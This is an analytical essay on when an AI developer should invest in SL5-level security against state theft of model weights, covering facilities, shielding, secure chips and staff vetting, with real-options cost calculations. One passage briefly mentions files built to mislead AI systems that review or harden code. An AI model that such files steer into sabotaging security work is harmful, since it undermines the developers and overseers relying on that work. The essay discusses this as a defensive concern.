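A secure facility is in some ways more like a power station than a widget factory, because the worst outcome may be not having it when it is needed. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that has to meet whatever demand arises. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year, with random swings. Each kilowatt of idle capacity costs the company $100 a year, and each kilowatt of shortage costs it $250. A new plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt plus a fixed $100 million, so the company builds occasionally and in large amounts. It can't stop construction of a plant once it has begun.

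The company has to choose how low its spare capacity may fall before it orders another plant, and how large that plant should be. When plants take one year to build, uncertainty delays investment, as it usually does. If the standard deviation of demand rises from 10 to 450 megawatts, the company orders its next plant about a year later and builds roughly 1,270 megawatts instead of 920. When plants take eight years to build, the same increase in uncertainty leads the company to order slightly earlier and build slightly smaller plants.

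A company that can build instantly can end a shortage quickly, so its main risk is getting stuck with plants it doesn't need. A company that takes eight years to build also risks a long shortage. More uncertainty increases both risks, which gives the second company a reason to build later and a reason to build earlier, and the two roughly cancel out.

For a developer, the equivalent of the model's shortage cost is the harm it risks during each year of an exposure gap, and the equivalent of the cost of idle capacity is what it pays to keep a facility it doesn't yet need. When plants take eight years to build, doubling the shortage cost to $500 makes the company in the model order them about 300 megawatts sooner, or about ten months at the average rate of growth. A developer that expects a theft to be very harmful should similarly start with more slack than its central forecast seems to require.

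Bar-Ilan and colleagues also found that if the interest rate is zero and the lead time exceeds about ten months, uncertainty has no effect on when the company builds or how much. This result deserves some caution because they calculated costs during construction as if demand followed its average path, which leaves out the shortages and surpluses that chance would add. Their explanation of why a company might build earlier doesn't depend on this simplification, but the finding that the effects of uncertainty cancel exactly does.

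In the same model, the company would pay almost nothing to build faster when demand is predictable. When demand is very uncertain (a standard deviation of 350 megawatts), it would pay up to $12 million a year to cut construction time from about ten months to zero.

### When the lead time is itself uncertain

A developer may not know how long a facility will take to build. *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) gives the example of Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish nuclear reactor. Construction began in 2005 and was expected to finish in 2009, but it didn't finish until 2022.

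In their model, a firm should invest earlier when its lead time is uncertain than when it has a fixed lead time of the same average length. Because later revenue is discounted more heavily, the firm gains more by finishing early than it loses by finishing late by the same amount. This result holds for every distribution of lead times. In the same model, uncertainty about demand always delays investment.

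Uncertainty about lead time can have a small effect on the investment threshold. Suppose a project will take either one year or nine, with equal probability, and the interest rate exceeds the growth rate of revenue by 5 percentage points. The firm should treat this as a fixed lead time of 4.6 years instead of the average of 5, which lowers its investment threshold by about 2 percent.

A developer has a different and stronger reason to allow for delays, because it gains very little from a facility that is ready before it has anything dangerous to protect. Suppose the developer in this example will need its facility in six years. Based on the average lead time of five years, it could wait a year before starting. But if the project takes nine years, starting today leaves an exposure gap of three years, and waiting a year makes it four. Finishing five years early if the project takes only one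 year doesn't compensate for that gap. A developer that plans around the average is therefore likely to start too late if a gap would be harmful.

### Why a long build can also be a reason to hold back

Majd and Pindyck (1987) studied a firm that builds gradually because it can spend only so much each year. It can halt midway if the project's prospects worsen, and it earns nothing until the work is complete. In their model, a long construction time makes the firm more reluctant to begin, because each payment buys little more than the right to make the next one, and the value of the finished project may fall before construction ends.

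The formula in Jeon and Nishihara gives the size of this effect in the simplest case, in which the firm pays everything at the start and cannot gain by closing the project later. A fixed lead time multiplies the standard threshold by e^(δh), where δ is the payout rate and h is the lead time in years. With a payout rate of 4 percent and a lead time of five years, the threshold rises by 22 percent. A firm that should otherwise wait until the benefits are twice the costs should wait until they are about 2.4 times the costs, because it pays today for benefits that begin five years later. More uncertainty raises the threshold further.

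The right to halt construction is unlikely to explain the difference between these results and those of Bar-Ilan and Strange, because that right makes starting less risky. Bar-Ilan and colleagues point out that a firm that pays in instalments can abandon the work and save part of the cost, so its investment is partly reversible. They expected this to strengthen their finding that uncertainty need not discourage investment when lead times are long.

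How the finished project pays off matters more. Bar-Ilan and Strange's firm can cut its losses by closing, and the electricity company pays heavily for every year it falls short. Majd and Pindyck's firm has no running cost to escape if things go badly, so volatility during construction doesn't raise the project's average value, and being late only delays its income. Without either feature, a lead time is mostly another reason for the firm to wait.

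The effect of lead time also depends on how the uncertain quantity moves. When Al-Foraih and colleagues modeled a price that tends to return to a long-run average, extending the lead time to ten years lowered the start price only slightly, because the firm could expect the price to be near its average by opening day regardless of the current price. If fears about state theft rise after each new model and then subside, a developer should give less weight to the latest scare than it would if each change in its estimate were likely to last.

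### A data centre, a chip order and a vetting programme

A secure data centre has some of the features that favour an early start. The developer can decline to activate it, and being late could be very expensive. An electricity company that runs short can buy power from its neighbours, but a developer can't rent SL5 protection if nobody has built it. The developer could hold its model back until the facility was ready, and the cost of waiting is the most that the exposure gap can cost it.

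An AI developer could in principle also halt construction if the threat receded, but commercial builders rarely stop once they have started. Jeon and Nishihara cite a study of American commercial construction in which builders abandoned about a third of projects during planning but completed more than 99 percent of those that reached construction. Stopping may be expensive, or perhaps only the sounder projects get that far. Either way, an AI developer shouldn't count on being able to stop halfway. Its main chance to change its mind comes before construction begins, and after that the project looks much like the single commitment in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model.

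A data centre ties up a great deal of money, which counts against starting early. If the developer couldn't use the building for anything else, it could avoid only a small share of the cost, and Majd and Pindyck's conclusion would fit better. The argument for building early therefore depends on how much of the investment could be reused, as well as on the lead time.

The lead time for special security features in chips depends more on the chip maker's design schedule than on how much the developer is willing to spend. A developer that misses one design has to wait for the next. This is close to the fixed lead time in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. If the developer pays for most of the chips when they arrive, the payments may also resemble those in Al-Foraih and colleagues' example. The developer then has a strong reason to settle the requirements early and comparatively little to lose if it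 later buys fewer chips.

Staff vetting looks more like the gradual project in Majd and Pindyck's model, since the developer can stop at any point. But the firm in the model gets nothing until the whole project is finished, whereas each vetted employee can be useful before the developer vets the next. A mistaken start therefore costs little. The main risk of starting very early is that people leave and the developer has to pay to vet their replacements.

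### The practical argument for starting now

People who want AI companies to start now rarely argue from option theory. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND argued that if AI systems become much more capable over the next few years, adequate security will require investments "starting today" that are larger than companies seemed likely to make. RAND also argued, without that condition, that AI companies must act immediately to prepare for future security needs, although nobody knows how AI will develop.

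The conditional version is easier to defend. If rapid progress is likely and the protections take years, a company that waits for certainty will probably be late. But a company that could install them in a month could accept the whole forecast and still wait. RAND's argument therefore depends on how long the protections take, as well as on how likely rapid progress is and how bad a theft would be.

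The following year, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, made the dependence on lead times explicit in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If American national security depended tomorrow on keeping AI systems safe from hostile states, he wrote, the country would "still be years away from being able to do so". He proposed a two-to-three-year national effort, led by the White House, to reach SL5, so that the protection would develop alongside dangerous capabilities instead of after them.

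Nevo wanted the country to have the tools to raise security quickly if AI became strategically important, even if it didn't use all of them at first. He called this "optionality", and argued that it would not in itself slow down AI development. He did not propose that companies start operating at SL5 straight away. That is a reasonable answer to people who worry about the operating cost, but not to those who object to the building cost, since the government would have to pay for the facilities even if no one ever activated them. Nevo put the cost of full-scale facilities at tens of billions of dollars, but did not estimate how likely the country was to need them.

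His plan covers software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared security operations, much of which no developer could do alone. He wanted government agencies to share technology that protects hardware against tampering, including some they had previously kept to themselves. Screening employees more thoroughly might require changes to employment law, for which he saw a precedent in the nuclear industry. He also suggested a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the national oil reserve, so that secure capacity could grow quickly in an emergency.

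These measures affect how much slack a developer has. It may be able to pay a builder to work faster, but it can't set the date on which Congress changes the law or order an intelligence agency to release a technology. If part of the lead time is outside its control, a developer that waits for a clear forecast may speed up the work much less than it expected by spending more.

For the facilities, Nevo recommended a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, and only then full-scale construction. The study would examine whether the government could convert existing buildings. The pilots would be able to run models but not train new ones from scratch. Engineers would use them to test equipment, train staff and solve design problems, and government clients could run sensitive work there. If a developer discovered that a model was dangerous only after training it, the developer could move it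 to a pilot site rather than leave it exposed for years until a full-scale site was ready.

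## The case for preparing in stages

Nevo's plan for a feasibility study, then pilot sites, then full-scale construction is a sequential, or compound, option. Each payment buys the right, but not the obligation, to take the next step sooner or more cheaply. This differs from paying for a building in instalments, where a developer that has signed the contract owes the rest of the money whatever happens. A developer that has paid only for a design can look at the latest forecasts and decide to stop.

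The firm in Majd and Pindyck's model, which builds gradually, also holds a sequential option, but a long construction time makes it more reluctant to begin. Preparing in stages is more attractive when a small early payment removes much of the delay.

### When a first stage is worth buying

In the version of Pindyck's factory that takes a year to build, waiting is worth $318 and starting now is worth $200. Suppose that the firm can also pay for some groundwork today, and that with the groundwork done it could build the factory instantly next year. If the price then rises to $150, the firm gains one extra year's sale. The price rises half the time, so the value of the groundwork today is

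0.5 × 150 / 1.1 = $68.

A firm should buy the groundwork if it costs $40, and then wait to see the price. If the groundwork costs $100, the firm should wait without buying it.

This treats the groundwork as an expense on top of the $800. If the firm would have to pay for the same work later, each dollar it spends now reduces next year's bill by a dollar, and it should be willing to spend up to $125.

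More generally, buying a first stage is better than simply waiting if

p × (G + S) / (1 + r) > C.

Here C is the cost of the first stage and p is the chance that the developer later goes ahead with the rest. G is the gain from having the protection sooner, S is the amount by which the first stage reduces the later bill, and r is the interest rate over the time between the two stages. For an AI developer, G is mostly the harm it avoids by shortening an exposure gap. (If building now is better than waiting, the first stage has to beat building now instead.)

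Even a cheap first stage can fail this test. A protection is ready only when its slowest part is ready. If the chips take four years and the building takes three, a payment that saves a year on the building does not make the protection ready any sooner. G is also zero if the warning will come early enough for the developer to do all the work afterwards. A first stage that saves no useful time is worth paying for only if it reduces the later bill enough to cover its own cost.

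Splitting the decision into stages also makes sense only if the developer expects to learn something between them. Otherwise, it should either complete the whole investment without pausing or not start it.

### What the SL5 Task Force would do first

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of choosing to. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only the measures with long lead times, because developers cannot add these at short notice. It draws on input from about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The acknowledgments include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

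The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028, which would leave no slack even if the plan went perfectly. The project's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is more pessimistic, forecasting that on the default path SL5 will probably come after automated research.

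ICD 705 is a 2010 directive on the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Thiergart and colleagues would apply parts of it to every area with a network path to the protected models. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that stays intact where pipes and cables pass through. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Each entrance has two sets of interlocking doors to stop anyone from following an authorised person inside.

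A developer can add guards and alarms later, but it would struggle to put an unbroken shell around a hall full of running machines. The choice of site also matters because the design relies on fences and controlled ground around the room, which may not fit on a cramped site.

The location of the computers is also hard to change. Under the draft, machines that work directly with a protected model's weights sit in isolated enclaves. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities, but no network may connect them directly. A hardware limit on the data leaving each enclave makes it impractical to send the weights out over the network, and larger transfers have to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites. A developer that spreads its computers over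 a dozen sites today may therefore be making SL5 harder to reach, even if it doesn't see this as a security decision.

Computers give off radio signals and disturb their power supply in ways that can reveal the data inside them. The American countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include shielding around the room, filters on the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to design these into the building from the start as far as they can.

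Racks that process the protected models also need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. But Thiergart and colleagues list how much shielding is required as an open question, so a developer that buys thousands of these racks now could end up with more shielding than it needs.

**Chips.** To protect a model even from the host computer, an AI chip needs an identity built in at the factory, memory that the host cannot read, encrypted links to other chips, and protection against physical tampering. It must also run only approved code. The chip maker has to include these features before "tapeout", when it sends the finished design for manufacture.

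Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial security designs do not try to stop physical attacks. A developer may be able to work around the first weakness by running only a small set of programs that it has checked for leaks. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the developer's work. The developer can't add tamper protection to a finished chip in the same way.

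The draft sorts every job into one of five tiers by access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the top two tiers also require interviews with the employee and with referees. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A developer with a finished building but too few top-tier staff would therefore have trouble operating it.

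Developers can't simply use the government's clearance system, which Thiergart considered too slow for the AI industry. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes other obstacles to private checks. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It is also hard to look for foreign influence discreetly in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request the report.

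A presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed help with vetting as one way federal agencies could assist AI companies. This help could matter a great deal, because Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

### Which steps commit most of the money

The four parts of the standard all take a long time, but a developer can begin each of them without paying for the whole thing. One reasonable way to divide the work is as follows:

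| Part | Steps that mainly shorten a later build | Steps that commit most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Choose a suitable site and design the rooms | Construct and equip the facility |
| Shielding | Settle the required strength, plan for it in the building design, test a few racks | Shield the whole facility and buy racks in bulk |
| Chips | Give chip makers the requirements before tapeout, test samples | Buy enough chips to train or run the models |
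| People | Define the tiers, resolve the legal questions, vet the first top-tier staff | Vet, monitor and rescreen the whole workforce |

Chip requirements are probably the best thing to start on early, because the chip maker sets the schedule and talking to it costs little compared with buying the chips. But a redesign costs the chip maker money, and it may refuse to do one just because a developer has talked to it. If it demands a guaranteed order, the developer is paying for much more than a first stage.

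Thiergart and colleagues divide the measures differently from the table, including constructing facilities and procuring hardware among those to plan years ahead. Their six-month target makes this hard to avoid, because a developer that wants to activate SL5 within six months must already have everything that takes longer to obtain, which probably includes the building, the chips and most of the vetted staff. In its full form, the Task Force's goal is closer to building now and activating later than to making a small first payment.

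A developer that expects 18 months' warning needs to prepare only enough to finish its security work within 18 months of the warning. Preparing enough to finish in six months would cost a good deal more and would help only if the warning turned out to be shorter than expected. The word "optionality" covers both plans, although the faster one may cost many times as much.

A developer could also build something smaller. The Task Force's page for prospective research fellows, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes the aim as protecting developers' core internal operations, which would need less space than protecting everything a developer does. The group plans to build a prototype data centre with AI developers "this year" and to measure how productive researchers are on a network with no outside connection. That would replace some guesswork about SL5's operating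 cost with evidence, and the evidence could be worth paying for even if the prototype did not shorten the later build.

### Leaving some of the work to AI

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, offered a different rule for choosing what to do first. He wanted developers to prepare so that they could turn SL5 on quickly, before somebody could steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research. He thought they did not yet need strong security at the time, but that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

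He expected AI to make some security work much faster before developers needed SL5. He suggested that for now they should perhaps concentrate on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that would let them automate other security projects later.

This fits well with option theory, since a developer has an extra reason to put off a task that will soon become much cheaper. Stein-Perlman did not list the tasks he had in mind, but AI could plausibly get very good at rewriting insecure software while doing little to speed up pouring concrete or interviewing an employee's former boss. A developer might also write precise specifications for its most important software now, so that AI systems can later write the code and check it against them.

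He wrote in a footnote that he did not know the details of what SL5 would cost, what should come first or how much of the work had to happen in sequence, and that he was "just sharing impressions from conversations with security people". His estimate of a couple of years is therefore weak evidence about lead times. His rule for choosing what to do first is easier to accept, because it depends only on AI speeding up some security tasks much more than others.

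The rule has a timing problem, because an AI that can rebuild a developer's software securely may itself be worth stealing. If that AI arrives only a few months before SL5 becomes necessary, there may not be time to use it. Attackers could also interfere with its work. Thiergart and colleagues warn about files designed to mislead AI systems that review or strengthen code, and say nobody can yet detect such files reliably. A developer that plans to leave this work to AI still needs trusted engineers to check the results.

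### The same argument applied to governments

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a parallel case that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the ability to regulate it well. Hiring experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and writing flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late.

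They would have governments spend almost without limit on this, even if a given measure had a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. They regard public money as trivial compared with the stakes, so the only downside that worries them is harm to innovation. A developer with a limited security budget can't use the same reasoning to choose between stages, because if money hardly matters, the argument supports a full-scale facility just as much as a feasibility study.

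Fist, Khan and colleagues use a more demanding test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any policy that prepares for automated AI research to impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. The formula for a first stage allows a developer to buy something that will probably go to waste, as long as it would prevent enough harm if it were needed. But the formula requires an estimate of that harm. A developer that can't make one could reasonably start with steps that pass the stricter test, such as choosing sites that would also suit an ordinary data centre.

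### Keeping a prepared protection ready

Preparations lose value over time. Under the draft standard, a developer has to rescreen its top-tier staff every 13 months, so someone it vets four years before activation will need three more checks before then. Some of these people will leave, and the developer will have to vet their replacements. Chips go out of date. The standard is still at version 0.1, and a later version could require changes to a finished building.

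The developer should include this upkeep in the cost of the first stage. It should also buy durable things early and perishable things late, unless the perishable ones take too long to get. A site and a building design may stay useful for years, but a large stock of chips would not. Vetting is harder to time because it is slow and goes out of date. A sensible compromise would be to build the vetting system early but put only a small core of staff through the top tier until activation looks likely.

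### Whether six months is realistic

Nobody has shown that a developer could activate SL5 in six months. The Task Force's target is six months in the draft standard, three to six months on its project page, and one to three months in the Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. These are design goals, and none comes from a trial.

As a rough comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security measures for SL3 and estimates that an organisation could put them in place within six to 12 months. A developer activating SL5 would already have a finished building and trained staff, but it would be aiming two levels higher. It would have to move its research onto an isolated network. Every program that works directly with the protected weights would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run, and researchers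 could no longer write and run code interactively on the machines that handle those weights.

Some of the technology may also not be ready. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between facilities against a hostile state, or whether research will produce a reliable way to detect data designed to sabotage a model. A developer can set money aside for these measures, but it cannot have them ready to deploy until somebody invents them.

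The prospects are better for the narrower goal of running trained models at SL5. In 2025 Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at that level at all, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities for this purpose can be built today with proven technology. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

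Those limits are tolerable for a finished model that does one job, but they would be very awkward for a research team that changes its code every day. Research is what the Task Force most wants to protect. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that it will have somewhere safe to put a dangerous model, but much less confident that it can keep improving the model there.

If a developer counts on activation taking six months and it takes 18, the developer is exposed for a year even though it did everything else on time. It should therefore plan around a longer estimate until a realistic trial supports the shorter one.

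### Preparing without ever activating

Preparation protects nothing until the developer activates the defences it has prepared. A developer could design facilities, attend workshops and publish its progress for years while its models had only ordinary defences. Each step might be reasonable, but together they could make customers and officials think the developer was much safer than it was.

Option theory can hide this problem because it assumes that whoever holds an option will use it when it is worth using. In the formula, p is the chance that the developer goes ahead, which may be much lower than the chance that it needs to. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will need SL5, but only a 20 percent chance that it would activate SL5 in that case. Then p is 10 percent, and the first stage is worth a fifth of what it would be to a developer that was sure to act.

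Developers are likely to hesitate to activate SL5 because it would slow research, and one that activates it alone risks falling behind its rivals. Stein-Perlman noted that the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the time all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. He also thought companies would probably not follow even those policies.

A developer can raise p by deciding in advance what would trigger activation and by giving someone outside the research team the authority to order it. Winter and Bullock similarly recommend regulations that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Because activation takes time, the developer must choose a trigger it can detect at least six months, and perhaps 18, before the protection has to work.

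## A worked comparison of waiting, building now and preparing in stages

This example compares the three positions using invented figures and no discounting. Suppose a developer is considering a secure facility that costs 100 and takes three years to build. Only the ratios between the figures matter, so 100 could stand for $100 million or $1 billion. There is a 30 percent chance that a model needing the facility will arrive in year 3, and a 70 percent chance that none ever will. The developer learns in year 1 whether the model will arrive. Each year that it has the model without the facility brings an expected loss of 150, which is the chance of a theft that year multiplied by the harm.

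The building time is plausible. In a dataset cited in *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), firms took about two years on average to install an ordinary facility. The yearly loss is much harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, so the developer has no record of past losses to average.

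### The expected cost of each plan

If the developer builds now, the facility opens in year 3, when the model either arrives or does not. The cost is 100 either way.

If it waits, it pays nothing in the 70 percent of cases where the model never comes. In the other 30 percent it starts building in year 1 and finishes in year 4, a year after the model arrives. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × (100 + 150) = 75.

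To prepare in stages, the developer spends 15 now on design and site work, which cuts the remaining build to two years and the remaining bill to 85. It then waits for the news. If it needs the facility, it starts the rest in year 1 and finishes in year 3, with no exposure gap. The expected cost is

15 + 0.3 × 85 = 40.5.

Preparing in stages costs less than building now because the developer does the same work on the same schedule but commits most of the money after it knows whether the model will arrive. It usually pays 15 and never more than 100. On these figures, building now can't be the cheapest plan unless the model is certain to arrive.

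But splitting the work often raises the total cost. If the builder charges 95 instead of 85 for the rest of the job, the developer should wait when the chance of needing the facility is below about 10 percent, prepare in stages when it is between 10 and 89 percent, and build now when it is higher. Doctors use a similar pair of thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer set one probability of disease above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

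The case for the first stage depends on the year it saves. If the developer spends the 15 and the rest still takes three years, perhaps because the chips were always going to arrive last, preparing in stages costs

15 + 0.3 × (85 + 150) = 85.5,

and waiting is cheaper. Tewari makes the same point about companies adopting AI, where a pilot that produces a polished demonstration but teaches the company nothing it can use later cannot justify much cost.

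Preparing in stages still beats waiting if the first stage saves about three months instead of a full year. If it saves six months, preparing in stages costs 63. If it saves the full year and every unit spent on it comes off the later bill, the developer could spend up to about 64 on the first stage, rather than 15, before waiting became cheaper. This matters for SL5, because a first stage that included much of the construction or hardware would cost far more than 15 percent of the total.

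### A rule for choosing between building now and waiting

Some protections have no useful first stage, so the developer has to choose between building now and waiting. If the model arrives, the developer pays for the facility under both plans, but waiting leaves it exposed for longer. If the model never arrives, building now wastes whatever part of the money the developer can't get back, and waiting wastes nothing. So it should build now when

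p × L × n > (1 − p) × U.

Here p is the chance that the model arrives, L is the loss from each unprotected year, n is the number of extra unprotected years that waiting causes, and U is the unrecoverable part of the cost. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 150 × 1 = 45 and the right side is 0.7 × 100 = 70. Waiting is better by 25, which is the difference between 100 and 75.

This is Bernanke's comparison, with the exposure gap counted as a cost of delay. The two sides are equal when p is 40 percent. In Pindyck's factory example, the firm should wait unless the chance of a high price exceeds 88 percent. The developer's threshold is much lower because a year's delay can cost it one and a half times the price of the facility, while the firm loses only one $100 sale by delaying an $800 factory.

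The formula counts only the extra exposure that waiting causes. If the facility takes only two years to build, the developer has a year of slack. It can wait for the news, start in year 1 and still finish in year 3, so waiting costs just 0.3 × 100 = 30. The left side of the rule is then zero, so even a very large yearly loss would not justify building now. The first stage isn't worth buying either, because it saves a year that the developer doesn't need.

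Now suppose that the facility takes four years to build. Starting today would still leave a one-year exposure gap if the model arrives, which raises the expected cost of building now to 145. Waiting would leave a two-year gap and cost 120. Both plans cost 45 more than before, so waiting is still cheaper by 25. The Institute for Security and Technology's forecast that SL5 will probably come after automated AI research describes a developer that is already late in this way. Being late is a good reason to shorten the build, but it doesn't by itself make the full commitment a better choice than it was before.

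Late news does change the ranking. If the facility takes three years but the developer doesn't learn the truth until year 2, waiting causes a two-year gap and costs 0.3 × (100 + 300) = 120, against 100 for building now. The two plans cost the same if the news arrives after about 19 months.

### A larger loss

Suppose that each unprotected year costs 300 instead of 150. Waiting then costs

0.3 × (100 + 300) = 120,

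so building now is the better of the two. The switch comes at a yearly loss of about 233. A developer and a government could therefore agree on every fact about the threat and the building and still disagree about when to start, if the developer counts only the harm to itself and the government counts the harm to everyone.

The staged plan still costs 40.5, because the facility is ready on time and the developer never suffers the larger loss.

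### News that may be wrong

So far the developer has learned the truth for certain in year 1. Suppose instead that it gets a signal that catches 80 percent of the cases in which the model is coming and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the cases in which it isn't. If the signal misses a real case, the developer finds out only when the model arrives in year 3. It then starts building, finishes in year 6 and has been exposed for three years. Waiting now has three ways to cost money:

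| What happens | Chance | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal catches a real case | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 100 + 150 = 250 | 60 |
| The signal misses a real case | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 100 + 450 = 550 | 33 |
| The signal gives a false alarm | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 100 | 14 |

The total is 107, so waiting has become slightly worse than building now. Missed cases are rare but account for almost a third of the cost. Eliminating only the false alarms would reduce the cost of waiting to 93, and eliminating only the missed cases would reduce it to 89.

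The first stage also helps here, because a developer that misses the signal has two years of work left instead of three. Preparing in stages costs about 70.

Waiting costs 32 more with the unreliable signal than with a perfect one. If the developer waits, it should be willing to pay up to 32 for monitoring and tests that would remove all the errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists evaluation standards and monitoring among the investments that hold up well across forecasts.

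An unreliable signal is much more useful if it arrives before the developer has used up any time. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, a company can hire security consultants for a year at a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after one month. It can expect to gain $440,000 if it hires them at once, or $600,000 if it waits a month and hires them only if the savings are large.

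In the next step of the example, the company can join a group of firms that share information about breaches. Membership gives the company an immediate signal that is right 85 percent of the time. The company hires the consultants at once if the signal points to large savings and otherwise waits the month. The expected gain rises to $646,000. Joining is better than waiting alone if the signal is right more than about 72 percent of the time.

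The same arrangement would help the developer. Suppose it could get the 80 percent signal today and still learn the truth in year 1. After an alarm, the chance that the model is coming would be 63 percent, well above the 40 percent threshold, so the developer should build at once. Without an alarm, it should wait. The expected cost of this policy is 53, compared with 75 for waiting without the signal. Gordon and colleagues' consultants can start work the day the company hires them, so a month's delay costs the company only a month's savings. An early hint can be worth more to a developer with no slack, because it can close the exposure gap entirely.

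### Money that the developer can recover

Building now looks expensive mainly because the developer wastes the whole 100 in seven cases out of ten. If half of the facility keeps its value as an ordinary data centre, the expected cost of building now falls to

100 − 0.7 × 50 = 65,

which is less than the 75 for waiting. The two are equal when the reusable share is about 36 percent. So a developer that can't improve its forecast may still be able to change the answer by choosing a building that would be useful anyway.

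Tewari's model contains a similar reversal. In one numerical case, where an early AI system can absorb only a fifth of later technical progress, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system can absorb four fifths, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The firm in his model risks being stuck with old technology, while the developer risks owning a facility it doesn't need, but in both cases an early commitment is easier to justify if it stays useful after the news arrives.

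The calculation changes again if the developer has already started. Suppose that a part-built facility needs another 40 and at most two more years. Finishing now costs 40. If the developer can pause for free, wait for the news and finish only if necessary, the expected cost is

0.3 × 40 = 12.

Money a developer has already spent is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the choice. A developer that has spent 60 and one that has spent 600 should make the same decision if the remaining cost and time are the same.

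Pausing is rarely free, since the builder's crew moves on and the site needs guarding. If the pause cost more than 28, finishing now would be cheaper. Even if the pause cost nothing, finishing now would be better if pausing made the work finish seven or eight months late. If the facility still needed three years, pausing would cost 0.3 × (40 + 150) = 57, and the developer should keep building. The case for pausing therefore depends as much on the year of slack as on the money.

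### Halting the model until the facility is ready

Suppose that a developer without a finished facility can halt the model at a cost of 100 a year in lost work and revenue, and that halting removes the danger. It would rather pay 100 than bear 150, so the cost of waiting falls to

0.3 × (100 + 100) = 60.

If the yearly loss from exposure rose to 300, waiting would still cost 60. With the unreliable signal, waiting would cost 86 instead of 107, again less than building now. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* reaches a comparable result for companies that use AI, whose best choice is to shut the AI down altogether if the potential loss from a breach is too large for their level of preparation.

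All of this depends on the developer actually halting. If it would continue under pressure from competitors, it should use the full exposure cost. Halting also protects the model only if nobody can steal the stored weights in the meantime, and the developer can't assume that while its better defences are unfinished.

### The cases together and what the calculation omits

Each row in this table changes one assumption in the basic example. The unit is the same throughout, and lower is better.

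| Case | Build now | Wait | Prepare in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 100 | 75 | 40.5 |
| First stage saves no time | 100 | 75 | 85.5 |
| Build takes two years | 100 | 30 | 40.5 |
| Build takes four years | 145 | 120 | 85.5 |
| News arrives in year 2 | 100 | 120 | 85.5 |
| Each unprotected year costs 300 | 100 | 120 | 40.5 |
| Signal misses 20% and gives 20% false alarms | 100 | 107 | 70.4 |
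| Half of the spending is reusable | 65 | 75 | 35.3 |
| Developer can halt the model for 100 a year | 100 | 60 | 40.5 |
| Part-built facility needs 40 more | 40 (finish) | 12 (pause) | – |

Preparing in stages does well partly because the example's assumptions favor it. Paying 15 percent of the cost completes a third of the schedule, and nothing the developer buys goes out of date. The results for building now and waiting are much closer, and a plausible change to a single input can reverse their ranking.

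The calculation also leaves out several things a real developer would have to consider, including risk aversion. Waiting costs 75 on average, but the developer actually pays either nothing or 250, and with the unreliable signal it may pay 550. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* notes that an expected loss is a lower bound on the cost to an organisation with ordinary attitudes to risk. A developer that gives the exposure loss twice the weight of its expected value should treat the 150 as 300, and so prefer building now to waiting. But risk aversion can't make building now better than the staged plan in the basic example, because the staged plan never costs more than 100.

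Discounting has the opposite effect. At an interest rate of 10 percent, with the exposure loss falling in year 3, waiting costs about 61 and preparing in stages about 38, while building now still costs 100. When the yearly loss is 300, discounting lowers the cost of waiting from 120 to about 95, which makes waiting cheaper than building now.

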